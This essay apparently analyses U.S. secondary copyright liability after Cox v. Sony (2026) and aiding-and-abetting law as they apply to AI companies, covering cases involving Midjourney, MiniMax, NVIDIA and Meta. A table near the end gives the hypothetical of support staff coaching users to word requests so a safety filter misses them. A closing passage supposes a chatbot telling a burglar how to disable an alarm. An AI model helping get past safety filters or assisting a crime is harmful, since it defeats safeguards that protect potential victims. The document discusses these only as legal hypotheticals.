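Congress never expressly made anyone liable for another person's copyright infringement, so the rules come from judges. In *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911), a film company had made a short film of the novel *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold it to distributors. The law professor Tyler Ochoa explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the Supreme Court assumed the film itself might be lawful under the statute of the time, but showing it in a theatre infringed the publisher's right to dramatise the book. The Court held Kalem liable for these showings because it had "invoked by advertisement" the use of its film to dramatise the story. By contrast, a shopkeeper who sells alcohol and merely knows that the buyer may use it unlawfully would not be an accomplice.

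Lower courts later gave knowledge more weight. In *Gershwin v. Columbia Artists* (1971), a federal appeals court in New York defined a contributory infringer as someone who knows of the infringing activity and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it. Because material contribution was enough, a company could be liable for knowingly supplying something important to an infringer even if it wanted the infringement to stop.

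In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court limited when knowledge of infringement can make a seller liable. Film studios had sued over the Betamax video recorder, which people used to copy television programmes. The Court held, by five votes to four, that Sony was not liable for selling a machine "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", even though it had constructive knowledge that some buyers would infringe. Recording a programme to watch later was one such use, and some broadcasters did not object to it. Sony did not need to show that most people used the recorder lawfully, only that it was capable of substantial lawful use.

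Sony had no further contact with its customers after the sale. Online services stay in contact with their users, and courts relied on that difference to make knowledge a basis for liability again. Napster ran an index of the music files on its users' computers, and in 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that the company could be liable if it had reasonable knowledge of specific infringing files and failed to act. In a 2007 case about Amazon and Google, the same court asked whether a service had actual knowledge of specific infringing material and could have taken simple measures against it. Copyright owners therefore had good reason to send notices that named particular files.

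Grokster and StreamCast tried to avoid the liability Napster had faced by distributing file-sharing software that did not need a central index. The Ninth Circuit thought *Sony* protected them because the software had lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) the Supreme Court disagreed, explaining that *Sony* prevents courts from presuming bad intent from a product's design but does not require them to ignore other evidence of intent. A company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringements that result.

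The evidence against the two companies was that they had courted former Napster users, had made no attempt to filter out infringing files, and earned more advertising revenue as people used the software more. The Court added that the lack of filters would not have been enough for liability by itself. That remark is useful to AI developers, whose filters against copyrighted output are often incomplete.

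### What the Court decided in Cox

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other music companies hired a firm, MarkMonitor, to find people sharing songs illegally. In about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an IP address that someone had used to infringe.

Cox sent warnings, suspended accounts after repeated notices and considered ending a subscriber's service after thirteen notices. It terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The music companies pointed to messages in which employees complained about the notices and did not want to lose revenue by acting on them. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified.

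A jury found Cox contributorily and vicariously liable for willfully infringing 10,017 works, and awarded $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected vicarious liability and ordered a new trial on damages. However, it upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept serving subscribers it knew were infringing.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a copyright owner can prove the necessary intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Inducement means actively encouraging infringement through specific acts, and a tailored service is one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had discouraged infringement, though feebly, and internet access has lawful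 uses, so Cox's knowledge of infringement and its failure to do more did not prove intent.

In the Model Penal Code's terms, the Court changed the mental state required for contributory infringement from knowledge to purpose. A service tailored to infringement is a partial exception, because a court may infer purpose from what the service can do. Knowledge is still necessary but no longer sufficient, so judges applying the new rule to AI companies have begun by asking whether the defendant knew of the infringement.

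Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had no basis for limiting liability to two routes. In *Grokster* the Court had said that *Sony* did not displace other rules of fault-based liability from the judge-made common law. Sotomayor would have kept one of these, aiding and abetting. Under that rule, a court can sometimes infer intent when a person acts knowing that a wrong is substantially certain to follow. She thought Cox lacked that knowledge because a notice identified only an internet connection, which a family, a coffee shop or a smaller internet company's thousands of customers might share.

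Sotomayor's other objection concerned the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which gives internet companies a safe harbor from some copyright claims if they adopt a reasonable policy of terminating repeat infringers. She argued that companies have no reason to adopt such a policy if they face no liability for serving known infringers. By her reading, a provider could safely accept a customer who announced that his last provider had cut him off for years of piracy. Thomas replied that the statute creates only defences and forbids courts to hold a company's failure to qualify against it. That is a fair reading of the text, but it does not address her point about incentives. Cox's own lawyer had conceded that the safe harbor would no longer have any effect under the company's proposed rule.

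The disagreement matters even more for AI companies than for internet providers. The operator of an image generator can usually trace each picture to the account that requested it. Suppose a studio reports an account, and the operator then sees that account generate another 500 pictures of the same cartoon character. Sotomayor's reason for excusing Cox would not apply, and a jury might infer that the operator meant to help. Under the majority's rule, however, the operator would not be liable, because it has neither encouraged the user nor built a service that is useless for anything else. Thomas did mention that internet providers have limited knowledge of how people use their connections and cannot directly control that use. A judge could cite those limits to confine the decision to internet providers, although neither of Thomas's two routes to liability depends on them.

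Ochoa criticizes how the majority arrived at its rule. The majority took the second route from Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's concurring opinion in *Grokster*, which only two other justices joined. That opinion never used the word "tailored" or suggested there were only two ways to prove contributory infringement. He also thinks the majority overlooked the difference between selling someone a recorder and continuing to serve them after learning what they do with it. He concedes that the rule is clear and fairly easy to apply, but predicts that copyright owners will try to broaden inducement and turn to vicarious liability.

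The decision applies only to copyright. In trademark law, under the Supreme Court's test, a supplier is still liable if it continues to supply someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing. An AI operator that ignores a notice about a generated logo may therefore face a greater risk of liability than one that ignores a notice about a generated drawing.

### The claims that plaintiffs gave up

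In 2025, judges in AI cases were still asking what developers knew. Judge Sidney Stein in New York let the *New York Times* pursue a contributory infringement claim against OpenAI and Microsoft because it had plausibly alleged that they knew, or had reason to know, that users were obtaining infringing copies of its articles. In California, Judge Eumi Lee at first dismissed a similar claim by music publishers against Anthropic, as Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports. She found that the publishers had not adequately alleged that Anthropic knew of particular infringements by its users. Later that year, she allowed an amended version to proceed.

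After *Cox*, OpenAI asked Stein for judgment on the claims against it. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, the *Times* and the *Daily News* agreed to drop their material-contribution claims. Stein dismissed those claims with prejudice, so the newspapers cannot bring them again. The newspapers also wanted to add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft, but in August 2026 Stein refused because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints so late. He did not decide whether those theories would have satisfied *Cox*.

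The media company Ziff Davis and the local newspaper group Advance Local also dropped their contributory claims. Stein dismissed the part of Ziff Davis's claim about newer OpenAI models, including GPT-5, without prejudice, so the company could in principle try again with evidence of inducement. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* predicts that most such claims against AI companies will end the same way. It argues that the tailored-service route is almost hopeless because the models can plainly create non-infringing works. That seems right for a claim about a whole general-purpose model.

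Midjourney, which runs an image generator, hopes to get the same result as OpenAI in its own case with Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. In July 2026 it asked for judgment on their contributory claim. Its main argument is that the studios do not allege that it affirmatively encouraged infringement (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). The studios replied that *Cox* concerns internet providers and leaves room for claims of intentional promotion, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

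In its final brief, on 25 August, Midjourney argued that much of the studios' case rests on unreasonable inferences or the conduct of third parties, as MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026) reports. No ruling on the motion has been reported since. A win for Midjourney would leave in place the studios' claims of direct infringement, for which they are still gathering evidence. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved an agreed procedure for handing over the training data for versions 4 to 8 of Midjourney's model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

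### MiniMax's advertisements

The same three studios are suing the Chinese company MiniMax and a Singapore affiliate, Nanonoble, over Hailuo AI, which generates images and short videos. On 22 May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case. As with every surviving claim described here, the judge had to accept the factual allegations in the complaint as true, and MiniMax can still dispute them.

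Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) describes the studios' allegations that MiniMax marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used generated pictures of their characters in advertisements on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram. The studios also allege that MiniMax paid Instagram users to promote the product with such pictures, and kept offering the service after they sent it a letter documenting the infringements. The law firm Offit Kurman adds that MiniMax sponsored tutorials on making videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park".

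Blumenfeld held that this targeted advertising was enough to plead inducement. His ruling is consistent with *Cox* because MiniMax allegedly advertised its product for the infringing use, as Kalem had done with its *Ben-Hur* film. The studios' letter would not be enough by itself after *Cox*, but it makes it harder for MiniMax to claim it had not realised what its advertisements were promoting.

The studios will also need to show that real users infringed. Their lawyers generated many of the examples in the complaint, and a lawyer does not infringe by making a test picture for the copyright owner. However, AI Law Wiki's *Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* notes that Nanonoble acknowledged other examples in the complaint, including videos that subscribers had posted on Instagram.

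### NVIDIA's scripts

NVIDIA offers the NeMo Megatron Framework, a set of software tools for building language models. Three authors allege that the framework included scripts that automatically download The Pile and prepare it for training. The Pile is a large collection of text that included Books3, a set of pirated books that Anthropic's co-founder also downloaded.

NVIDIA (2026) argued in its brief that the claim failed both parts of the *Cox* test because the plaintiffs had not alleged any advertising or encouragement, and the framework was a general development platform with substantial lawful uses. In NVIDIA's view, the plaintiffs were complaining only that the company knew what its tools could do and had failed to stop customers from downloading The Pile.

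On 5 May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar let the contributory infringement claim against NVIDIA proceed by both routes. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) describes his reasoning. On inducement, he reasoned that NVIDIA had allegedly trained its own models on The Pile, so its knowledge went beyond the possibility that others might misuse its product. He treated developing and distributing scripts to fetch and extract copyrighted files as active encouragement, because advertising is only one example of inducement. On the second route, he considered the scripts rather than the whole framework, and accepted the allegation that their only purpose was to speed up infringement.

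The inducement ruling has reasonable support. In *Grokster* the Court cited instructing others how to infringe as an example of inducement, and a script that downloads pirated books for the customer goes further than instructions. NVIDIA might answer that its purpose was to help customers train models. It would then matter whether anyone at the company knew, when they wrote the scripts, that The Pile contained pirated books.

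The tailored-service ruling is more vulnerable, partly because it depends on how narrowly a court defines the service. The Betamax would have looked worse if the Court had considered only its record button. Tigar's approach still makes sense for a script that fetches one collection, because such a script is separate software with one job. But The Pile contains much besides Books3, and NVIDIA said it had trained one of its models only on other parts. If customers could use the scripts for those parts alone, the scripts had a lawful use.

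NVIDIA could also argue that the customers did not infringe because training on the books was fair use. If that argument succeeds, NVIDIA cannot be secondarily liable, because there was no direct infringement. Judges Alsup and Chhabria have disagreed about whether training can excuse the initial download from a pirate library, so the authors' contributory claim may depend on which of them is right.

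### Torrenting at Meta

Several of the surviving claims against Meta concern how it obtained data rather than what anyone did with its finished models. In *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), two producers of adult films allege that Meta used BitTorrent to download at least 2,396 of their films for AI training. They traced 157 of the downloads to Meta's corporate internet addresses and thousands more to other addresses that they say Meta controlled.

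Meta suggested that employees, contractors or visitors had downloaded the films for their own entertainment. Judge Lee, who is also hearing the publishers' case against Anthropic, found a coordinated effort more plausible. On one day in December 2022, the addresses downloaded pornography alongside a *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* series and a *Teen Titans* film, apparently because every file name contained the word "teen". Another time, they downloaded eight episodes of the comedy *Ted Lasso* out of order. A program searching for keywords would explain both patterns better than people choosing what to watch.

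On 11 June 2026, Lee allowed claims of direct, vicarious and contributory infringement to proceed. For the contributory claim, the alleged direct infringers were Meta's own employees. Lee accepted that, after *Cox*, giving them computers and internet access would not be enough to make Meta liable. But the film companies also alleged that Meta had set up a download program and private cloud servers, which she called "tools tailored to infringe copyrighted works using BitTorrent". She concluded that Meta had taken active steps to encourage the torrenting.

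This confusingly combines the two routes, although inducement and tailoring a tool to infringement are separate tests. Cloud servers, at least, have many lawful uses. Lee also left open whether the companies had alleged material contribution, as though that might still support a claim. Her result is easier to defend than her reasoning, because managers who ordered employees to torrent copyrighted films would clearly have encouraged infringement. But a company that orders its staff to copy films for its business infringes directly, so the contributory claim adds little. It would matter mainly if the direct claim failed, and then the evidence of an order might well fail too.

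In *Entrepreneur Media v. Meta* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the contributory claims concern the pieces of books that Meta allegedly uploaded to other people while torrenting. Judge Chhabria refused to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's contributory claim in an opinion that does not cite *Cox*, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The omission is odd because Meta had sent him a letter about *Cox* within days of the decision, as *Meta, NVIDIA already cite Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on how the new *Cox* test applies to torrenting.

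The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* got permission to add the same contributory claim on the day the Supreme Court decided *Cox*. Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California scolded their lawyers for noticing the claim so late and granted the request "reluctantly", mainly to protect other authors who might later join the case. He did not consider whether the claim was sound, but he explained why the plaintiffs wanted it. They already had a direct claim that Meta distributed their books, but the way torrenting works might give Meta a defence to that claim and not to the contributory one. He will not hear arguments for judgment on the uploading claims until 25 February 2027.

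Neither *Cox* route was designed for this situation. Thomas wrote about the provider of a service and its users, whereas Meta was one participant among many in a file-sharing network. Uploading a piece of a pirated book is more than knowing about infringement and doing nothing. But if Meta's software uploaded by default while Meta was downloading books for itself, it is not clear that anyone at the company wanted strangers to get the books. Evidence that engineers chose to upload more so that they could download faster would help the authors a little, because it would show that the uploading was deliberate. Its purpose, however, would still have been to speed up Meta's own downloads.

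The authors could instead argue that a piece of a pirated book has no substantial lawful use for the person who receives it. Meta would answer that the recipient might also be training a model, and that the piece is not a "service" in any ordinary sense. A direct claim for distribution describes Meta's conduct better, if the authors can overcome the technical defence. Direct claims also did better than secondary ones in another 2026 ruling, on music in Meta's social media products. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed every secondary claim over 243 songs, many recorded by Eminem, but let the publishers pursue Meta for copying and storing the songs itself.

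### Ignoring a notice

Under one early ruling, some of the old law would still apply to companies that ignore complaints. The photographer Michael Grecco sent Twitter, now called X, more than 100 notices about pictures that users had posted, and alleges that the company did nothing. On 31 March 2026, six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in Los Angeles let his contributory infringement claim proceed. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that she distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, while Twitter had allegedly ignored notices about specific works.

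That is a factual difference, and Thomas relied on Cox's warnings when he found no inducement. But a company that does nothing has not actively encouraged anyone, and Thomas wrote that liability cannot rest only on knowledge and "insufficient action". The ruling is therefore hard to reconcile with *Cox*, and an AI operator would have a good chance of persuading another judge not to follow it. The Supreme Court has shown no sign of wanting such exceptions. In April it set aside a similar appeals court decision against another internet provider, Grande Communications, and sent the case back for reconsideration.

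An operator would still be unwise to discard its complaints system. An ignored notice can support a claim of inducement when there is other evidence of encouragement, as the missing filters did in *Grokster*. The notice may also be relevant to a claim of direct infringement, where *Cox* is no defence and knowledge can raise the damages.

### Vicarious liability

A copyright owner who cannot prove intent may still be able to prove vicarious liability. A defendant is vicariously liable if it had the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it, even if it did not know of the infringement. The doctrine grew out of an employer's liability for its employees, but courts long ago extended it to businesses that control the place where others infringe. In *Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996), the Ninth Circuit applied it to the operator of a flea market where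 traders sold counterfeit recordings. The operator could remove the traders, and it earned admission and parking fees from customers who came for the recordings.

The Supreme Court did not address vicarious liability in *Cox* because it had declined to review the Fourth Circuit's ruling on it. That ruling shows how hard the financial requirement can be to meet. Cox's subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, and there was no evidence that they had chosen Cox, or paid it more, for the chance to infringe. The music companies showed that the worst offenders tended to buy more expensive plans, but those households might have bought them to stream a lot of films.

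In the NVIDIA case, Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim on both grounds but allowed the authors to try again. NVIDIA controlled its own tools but, as far as the complaint showed, could not stop customers from getting The Pile elsewhere or using it. The authors also had not alleged facts showing that access to The Pile drew customers to NVIDIA.

Lee was more generous to the plaintiffs in *Strike 3*. She readily found control, because an employer can control what employees do at work. On financial interest, she compared Meta with Napster, which had expected a larger music library to attract more users. Meta allegedly expected better training data to attract people to its AI products. She rejected the argument that Meta had benefited simply by not paying for licences, since the Ninth Circuit does not count that as a direct financial benefit.

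One weakness in her comparison is that Napster's users came to the service for the infringing songs, whereas users of Meta's AI don't know which films its developers downloaded. If better data always counts as a direct financial benefit, almost any company that trains a commercial model on infringing material meets this requirement. That may not matter much for copying by Meta's own employees, because the company would be liable for it anyway.

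Claims over users' output are more threatening to operators that host their models, because these operators have much more control than Cox had. They will probably argue that they cannot recognise every infringing picture among millions, and the Ninth Circuit requires both the legal right and the practical ability to stop the infringement. That argument is weaker if the operator already blocks nudity or politicians' names and could add a list of cartoon characters.

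The financial requirement would then decide many cases. An operator that charges a flat monthly fee can rely on the Fourth Circuit's reasoning unless customers subscribe in order to make pictures of protected characters. An operator that charges per picture benefits more directly, because it earns money from each infringing picture. A developer that has published its model's weights faces much less risk, since it cannot supervise people who run their own copies.

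### Three hypothetical products

The first hypothetical company offers a general image generator. Its staff know that thousands of users make pictures of film characters every day, and several studios have sent it lists of accounts. It has never promoted that use. Under *Cox* it is not contributorily liable, even though it knows about the accounts, because it has not encouraged the infringements and its model has many lawful uses. Small features of the product could change this. If the home page suggests a famous character's name as a prompt, the company has taken a specific step towards infringement. If staff wrote internally that new subscribers come for the characters, the message would be weak evidence alone, but a court could combine it with such a prompt and a decision to remove a filter.

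If a second company fine-tunes a published model on one studio's films and sells the result as a way to draw that studio's characters, its sales page is probably enough to prove inducement. Liability under the tailored-service route is less certain. The company would argue that buyers can make parodies, that the studio could license some uses, and that the altered model can still draw unrelated images. A court that followed Tigar would consider what the fine-tune adds to the original model, so the ability to draw unrelated images would be irrelevant. Parody is a better defence, but the company would need to show that parody is a substantial or commercially significant use of this product.

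The studio might not need to rely on secondary liability. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024) describes a 2024 ruling on Stable Diffusion in which a judge accepted, at the pleading stage, that a model may contain copyrighted works in mathematical form. If this fine-tune contains the characters in that sense, the company infringes each time it sells a copy. The developer of the original model would normally escape contributory liability, even if it knew that people were selling such fine-tunes.

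The third company also has a general model but runs an advertisement in which a superhero from a well-known film flies over a city. The company made or used that picture itself, so the studio can sue it for direct infringement without proving any mental state. The advertisement is also evidence of inducement, because viewers may reasonably take it as an invitation to make something similar. The evidence is stronger if the company tells viewers in the text to try their favourite heroes, and weaker if the picture appeared once among hundreds of original scenes and the company withdrew it after a complaint. A customer's post showing the same superhero would not be evidence of inducement unless the company had paid for or promoted it.

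Even if a company clearly invites infringement, it may not be liable for everything its users copy. In *Grokster*, the Supreme Court imposed liability for the infringements that resulted from the encouragement, and the two defendants had built their whole business on infringement. A court would have to decide whether one superhero advertisement also encouraged a user who never saw it, or who used the model to copy a different studio's character. The MiniMax case may be the first in which a court answers this, because the studios allege a long campaign involving many characters.

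## Aiding and abetting outside copyright law

To hold a company responsible when someone uses its chatbot to defraud a pensioner, a prosecutor or victim would usually have to show that the company aided and abetted the fraud. *Cox* has no bearing on such a case. Courts have worked out how the old doctrine of aiding and abetting applies to large companies mainly in cases about social media and guns.

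### The criminal rule

In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court explained that a person aids and abets a crime by taking an affirmative act to further it, intending to facilitate the whole crime. Justus Rosemond had taken part in a marijuana sale in which someone on the sellers' side fired a gun. He could be guilty of aiding an armed drug deal only if he had known about the gun early enough to walk away.

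Under this rule, someone who actively takes part in a crime, knowing all the facts that make it one, has the required intent. But the Court did not decide what would prove intent in a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring" how the buyer will use the weapon. The operator of an AI service is much more like the shop owner than like Rosemond.

Courts often quote Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1938 that the helper must take part in the venture "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Unlike conspiracy, aiding and abetting does not require an agreement with the criminal, so the intent requirement is the main protection for people whose ordinary jobs happen to help criminals, such as postal workers who deliver their letters.

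### The civil rule and its sliding scale

The main modern authority on civil claims is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). On 1 January 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a federal law that lets victims of terrorism claim damages from anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". It alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms.

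When Congress created this kind of claim in 2016, it told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Linda Hamilton lived with Bernard Welch, a burglar, and kept the books for his sales of stolen goods. Welch killed Michael Halberstam during a burglary. Hamilton was not there, but a federal appeals court held her liable for the death because violence was a foreseeable risk of the burglaries she had helped make profitable. The court required three things: that someone else committed a wrong, that the defendant was generally aware of playing a role in illegal activity, and that the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

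Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a unanimous Court in *Taamneh*, accepted that the family had adequately alleged the first two. On the third, he explained that courts weigh the defendant's knowledge and its assistance together. The less substantial the help, the stronger the evidence must be that the defendant meant to give it. If the help was direct and extraordinary, a court can more readily infer that the defendant was a conscious participant. A locksmith who cuts a robber a key to the bank's vault helps so specifically that a plaintiff needs little other evidence of intent. A power company that supplies the robber's flat gives almost no help, so a plaintiff would need proof that it wanted to support the robbery.

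The social media companies were much closer to the power company. The family did not allege that the gunman had ever used the platforms or that ISIS had used them to plan the attack. The companies' recommendation algorithms had shown ISIS videos to people likely to watch them, but Thomas considered the algorithms "agnostic" because they treated all content this way. He also found that communication services have no general duty to cut off customers who use them for crime. Because the family could not connect the platforms' help to this particular attack, its theory would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack in the world. Such broad liability would require "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance", like Hamilton's help with Welch's burglaries.

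Thomas suggested that a company might be liable on weaker evidence of its mental state if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, sold something very dangerous to a terrorist group, or deliberately promoted one group's content.

The decision's reach beyond terrorism is debatable. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* points out that courts could apply the decision's reasoning whenever a statute leaves "aiding and abetting" undefined. However, Thomas described the criminal and civil rules as only roughly similar, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that the same principles might not apply in other contexts.

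### Knowing that some dealers supply traffickers

Two years later, the Court applied these principles to Mexico's lawsuit against seven American gun manufacturers. Federal law protects gun companies from most suits over criminal misuse of their products, with an exception for companies that knowingly break the laws on selling guns. Mexico tried to use the exception by alleging that the manufacturers had aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers.

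In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, had "little doubt" that some dealers made illegal gun sales and that the manufacturers knew it, but she held that Mexico had not alleged enough for the case to continue. A post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), reproduces much of her reasoning. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale or named the dealers. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico did not explain how a manufacturer would learn what those dealers were doing. By Mexico's own account, the manufacturers also treated honest and dishonest dealers alike.

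Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction for conspiring with a small-town doctor who sold narcotics illegally. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets every month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It offered him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

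Mexico also complained that the manufacturers could have policed their dealers. Kagan called that a failure to act, which rarely amounts to aiding and abetting. Traffickers liked the manufacturers' military-style rifles and guns with Spanish names, but that did not help Mexico's case because many law-abiding customers liked them too. An AI company could make the same argument about a model's ability to write fluent, persuasive emails in forty languages, which is useful to exporters and charities as well as swindlers.

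The chain of distributors also has a parallel in AI. A developer that publishes its model's weights, or sells access to companies that build products with it, may know very little about the people who use it. But Kagan relied partly on Congress's wish to protect gun manufacturers, and AI developers have no comparable statute. The gun statute is also why Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting instead of negligence. Victims of AI misuse can often plead negligence, which does not require intent.

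### Backpage and FedEx

Just Security compares two federal prosecutions to show what kinds of evidence inside a company can reveal intent. The first was against the managers of Backpage, a classified-advertising site where many of the ads were for prostitution. In 2018 a grand jury indicted seven people under laws including the Travel Act, which applies to anyone who uses interstate commerce with the intent to promote or facilitate certain crimes. Liability under the Travel Act is primary, but the intent it requires is much like that for aiding and abetting.

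According to the indictment, Backpage staff deleted explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements and then published the remaining text. They told advertisers how to change their wording to pass the site's moderation. Backpage also pursued the prostitution market when its main competitor, Craigslist, closed its adult section, and it used contractors abroad to create more advertisements.

Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, and its sales director, Dan Hyer, pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In November 2023 a jury convicted three more executives, including the co-founder Michael Lacey, who was convicted only of money laundering. The jury acquitted two managers who had supervised the moderators. Even strong evidence of what a company did may not prove what each person in it intended.

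The second prosecution began in 2014, when a grand jury charged FedEx with distributing controlled drugs and conspiring to do so. FedEx had carried parcels for online pharmacies that allegedly supplied drugs to anyone who filled in a questionnaire. The indictment alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had told FedEx that supplying drugs this way was illegal, and that it had kept some of these pharmacies as customers after learning of their owners' arrests and convictions. Its competitor UPS paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

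FedEx chose to go to trial before Judge Charles Breyer in San Francisco. Four days into the trial, the Justice Department dropped the case without explanation. Breyer had just asked prosecutors to call two drug-enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx but had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. He had also reportedly doubted prosecutors could prove that FedEx knew about the illegal drugs and intended their illegal distribution.

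Just Security attributes the different outcomes to three factors. The last column of the table gives possible examples of similar evidence against an AI company.

| Factor | Backpage | FedEx | Similar evidence against an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific the help was | Staff edited individual advertisements and coached advertisers | It delivered parcels | Support staff tell a user how to word a request so that the safety filter misses it |
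| Whether the help mainly served criminals | The coaching was useful only for selling something illegal | Lawful customers got the same service | Engineers add a feature that nobody but a fraudster would need |
| Whether the business was shaped around them | Managers pursued the prostitution market for profit | Online pharmacies were a small part of its business | Managers plan how to keep customers they know to be criminals |

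These factors are sensible ways to infer purpose from conduct, and they explain why the pharmacy in *Direct Sales* lost and the gun manufacturers won. But they leave out how much the company knew about particular customers, which was the most serious allegation against FedEx. If the indictment was right, FedEx knew which of its customers were breaking the law, whereas the gun manufacturers knew only that some dealers were.

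Just Security concludes that knowledge is generally not enough for aiding and abetting liability, even when combined with indifference or assistance. *Taamneh* supports that conclusion for general knowledge. The FedEx case offers little support for extending it to defendants who knew they were helping criminals, because the government abandoned the prosecution, so it set no precedent, and Breyer seems to have doubted that FedEx had that knowledge.

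### The Justice Department's policy and Roman Storm

In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said in a speech that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He added that developers of neutral tools should generally not be responsible for other people's misuse of those tools if the developers have no criminal intent. Galeotti was talking about cryptocurrency, but he called the law "technology neutral". Just Security infers that the department is currently less likely to charge AI developers without clear evidence of criminal intent.

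That is a reasonable prediction, although Galeotti largely restated the rule in *Rosemond*. The policy does not bind state authorities, such as those investigating OpenAI in Florida, and a later administration could abandon it. It also leaves prosecutors to decide when a tool is neutral.

The prosecution of Roman Storm tests that policy. Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace a payment. Criminals used it to hide stolen money. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) lists three charges against Storm: conspiracy to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business and to violate sanctions. Earlier in the same month as Galeotti's speech, a New York jury convicted him of the money-transmitting conspiracy but could not agree on the other two charges.

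The department did not drop the case after the speech, and prosecutors want to retry Storm on both unresolved charges. Storm has asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. In August 2026, with that motion still undecided, Failla postponed the retrial to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The count on which the jury convicted him carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports his defence.

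Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that the group warned in its brief that upholding the conviction would let the government prosecute any programmer whose code other people later misuse. That overstates the risk, because the charge concerned a business that moved money, including money its operators allegedly knew came from crime, and someone who only publishes code does not run such a business. The verdict also doesn't show that the jurors thought Storm wanted thieves to succeed.

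The group's argument is stronger for the parts of Tornado Cash that nobody could control. In late 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction Tornado Cash's "immutable" smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that no one can alter. A developer that publishes its model's weights is in a similar position, so prosecutors would have to look for intent in the decision to publish or in anything the developer did for users afterwards. The operator of a paid chatbot, by contrast, runs a continuing business. In February 2026 members of both parties in Congress backed a bill to protect software developers from prosecution, but anyone drafting such a law has to distinguish writing code from running a business.

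### Whether an answer is more than hosting

The result in *Taamneh* might have been different if the platforms had written new answers for individual users, as chatbots do, instead of passing on videos that ISIS had made. If a burglar describes a warehouse's alarm system and the chatbot explains how to disable it, the advice fits that burglar's plan and may not exist anywhere else. Thomas listed advising among the classic ways of abetting an offence. Because the help is direct and potentially substantial, a victim could argue that the sliding scale requires less evidence of what the company knew.

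The company can reply that none of its staff saw the question or chose the answer. Its software produced the advice by the same process it uses for recipes and cover letters, so the software is as "agnostic" as a recommendation algorithm. Aiding and abetting also requires conscious participation, which a court has to find in a person.

The reply is the better argument when nobody at the company has read the conversation. A court can infer intent from very direct help because people who give such help normally know what they are doing, but it cannot infer that knowledge if no employee was aware of the burglar. The victim's argument shows only that the assistance was substantial, and the statute in *Taamneh* also required the defendant to have given it knowingly.

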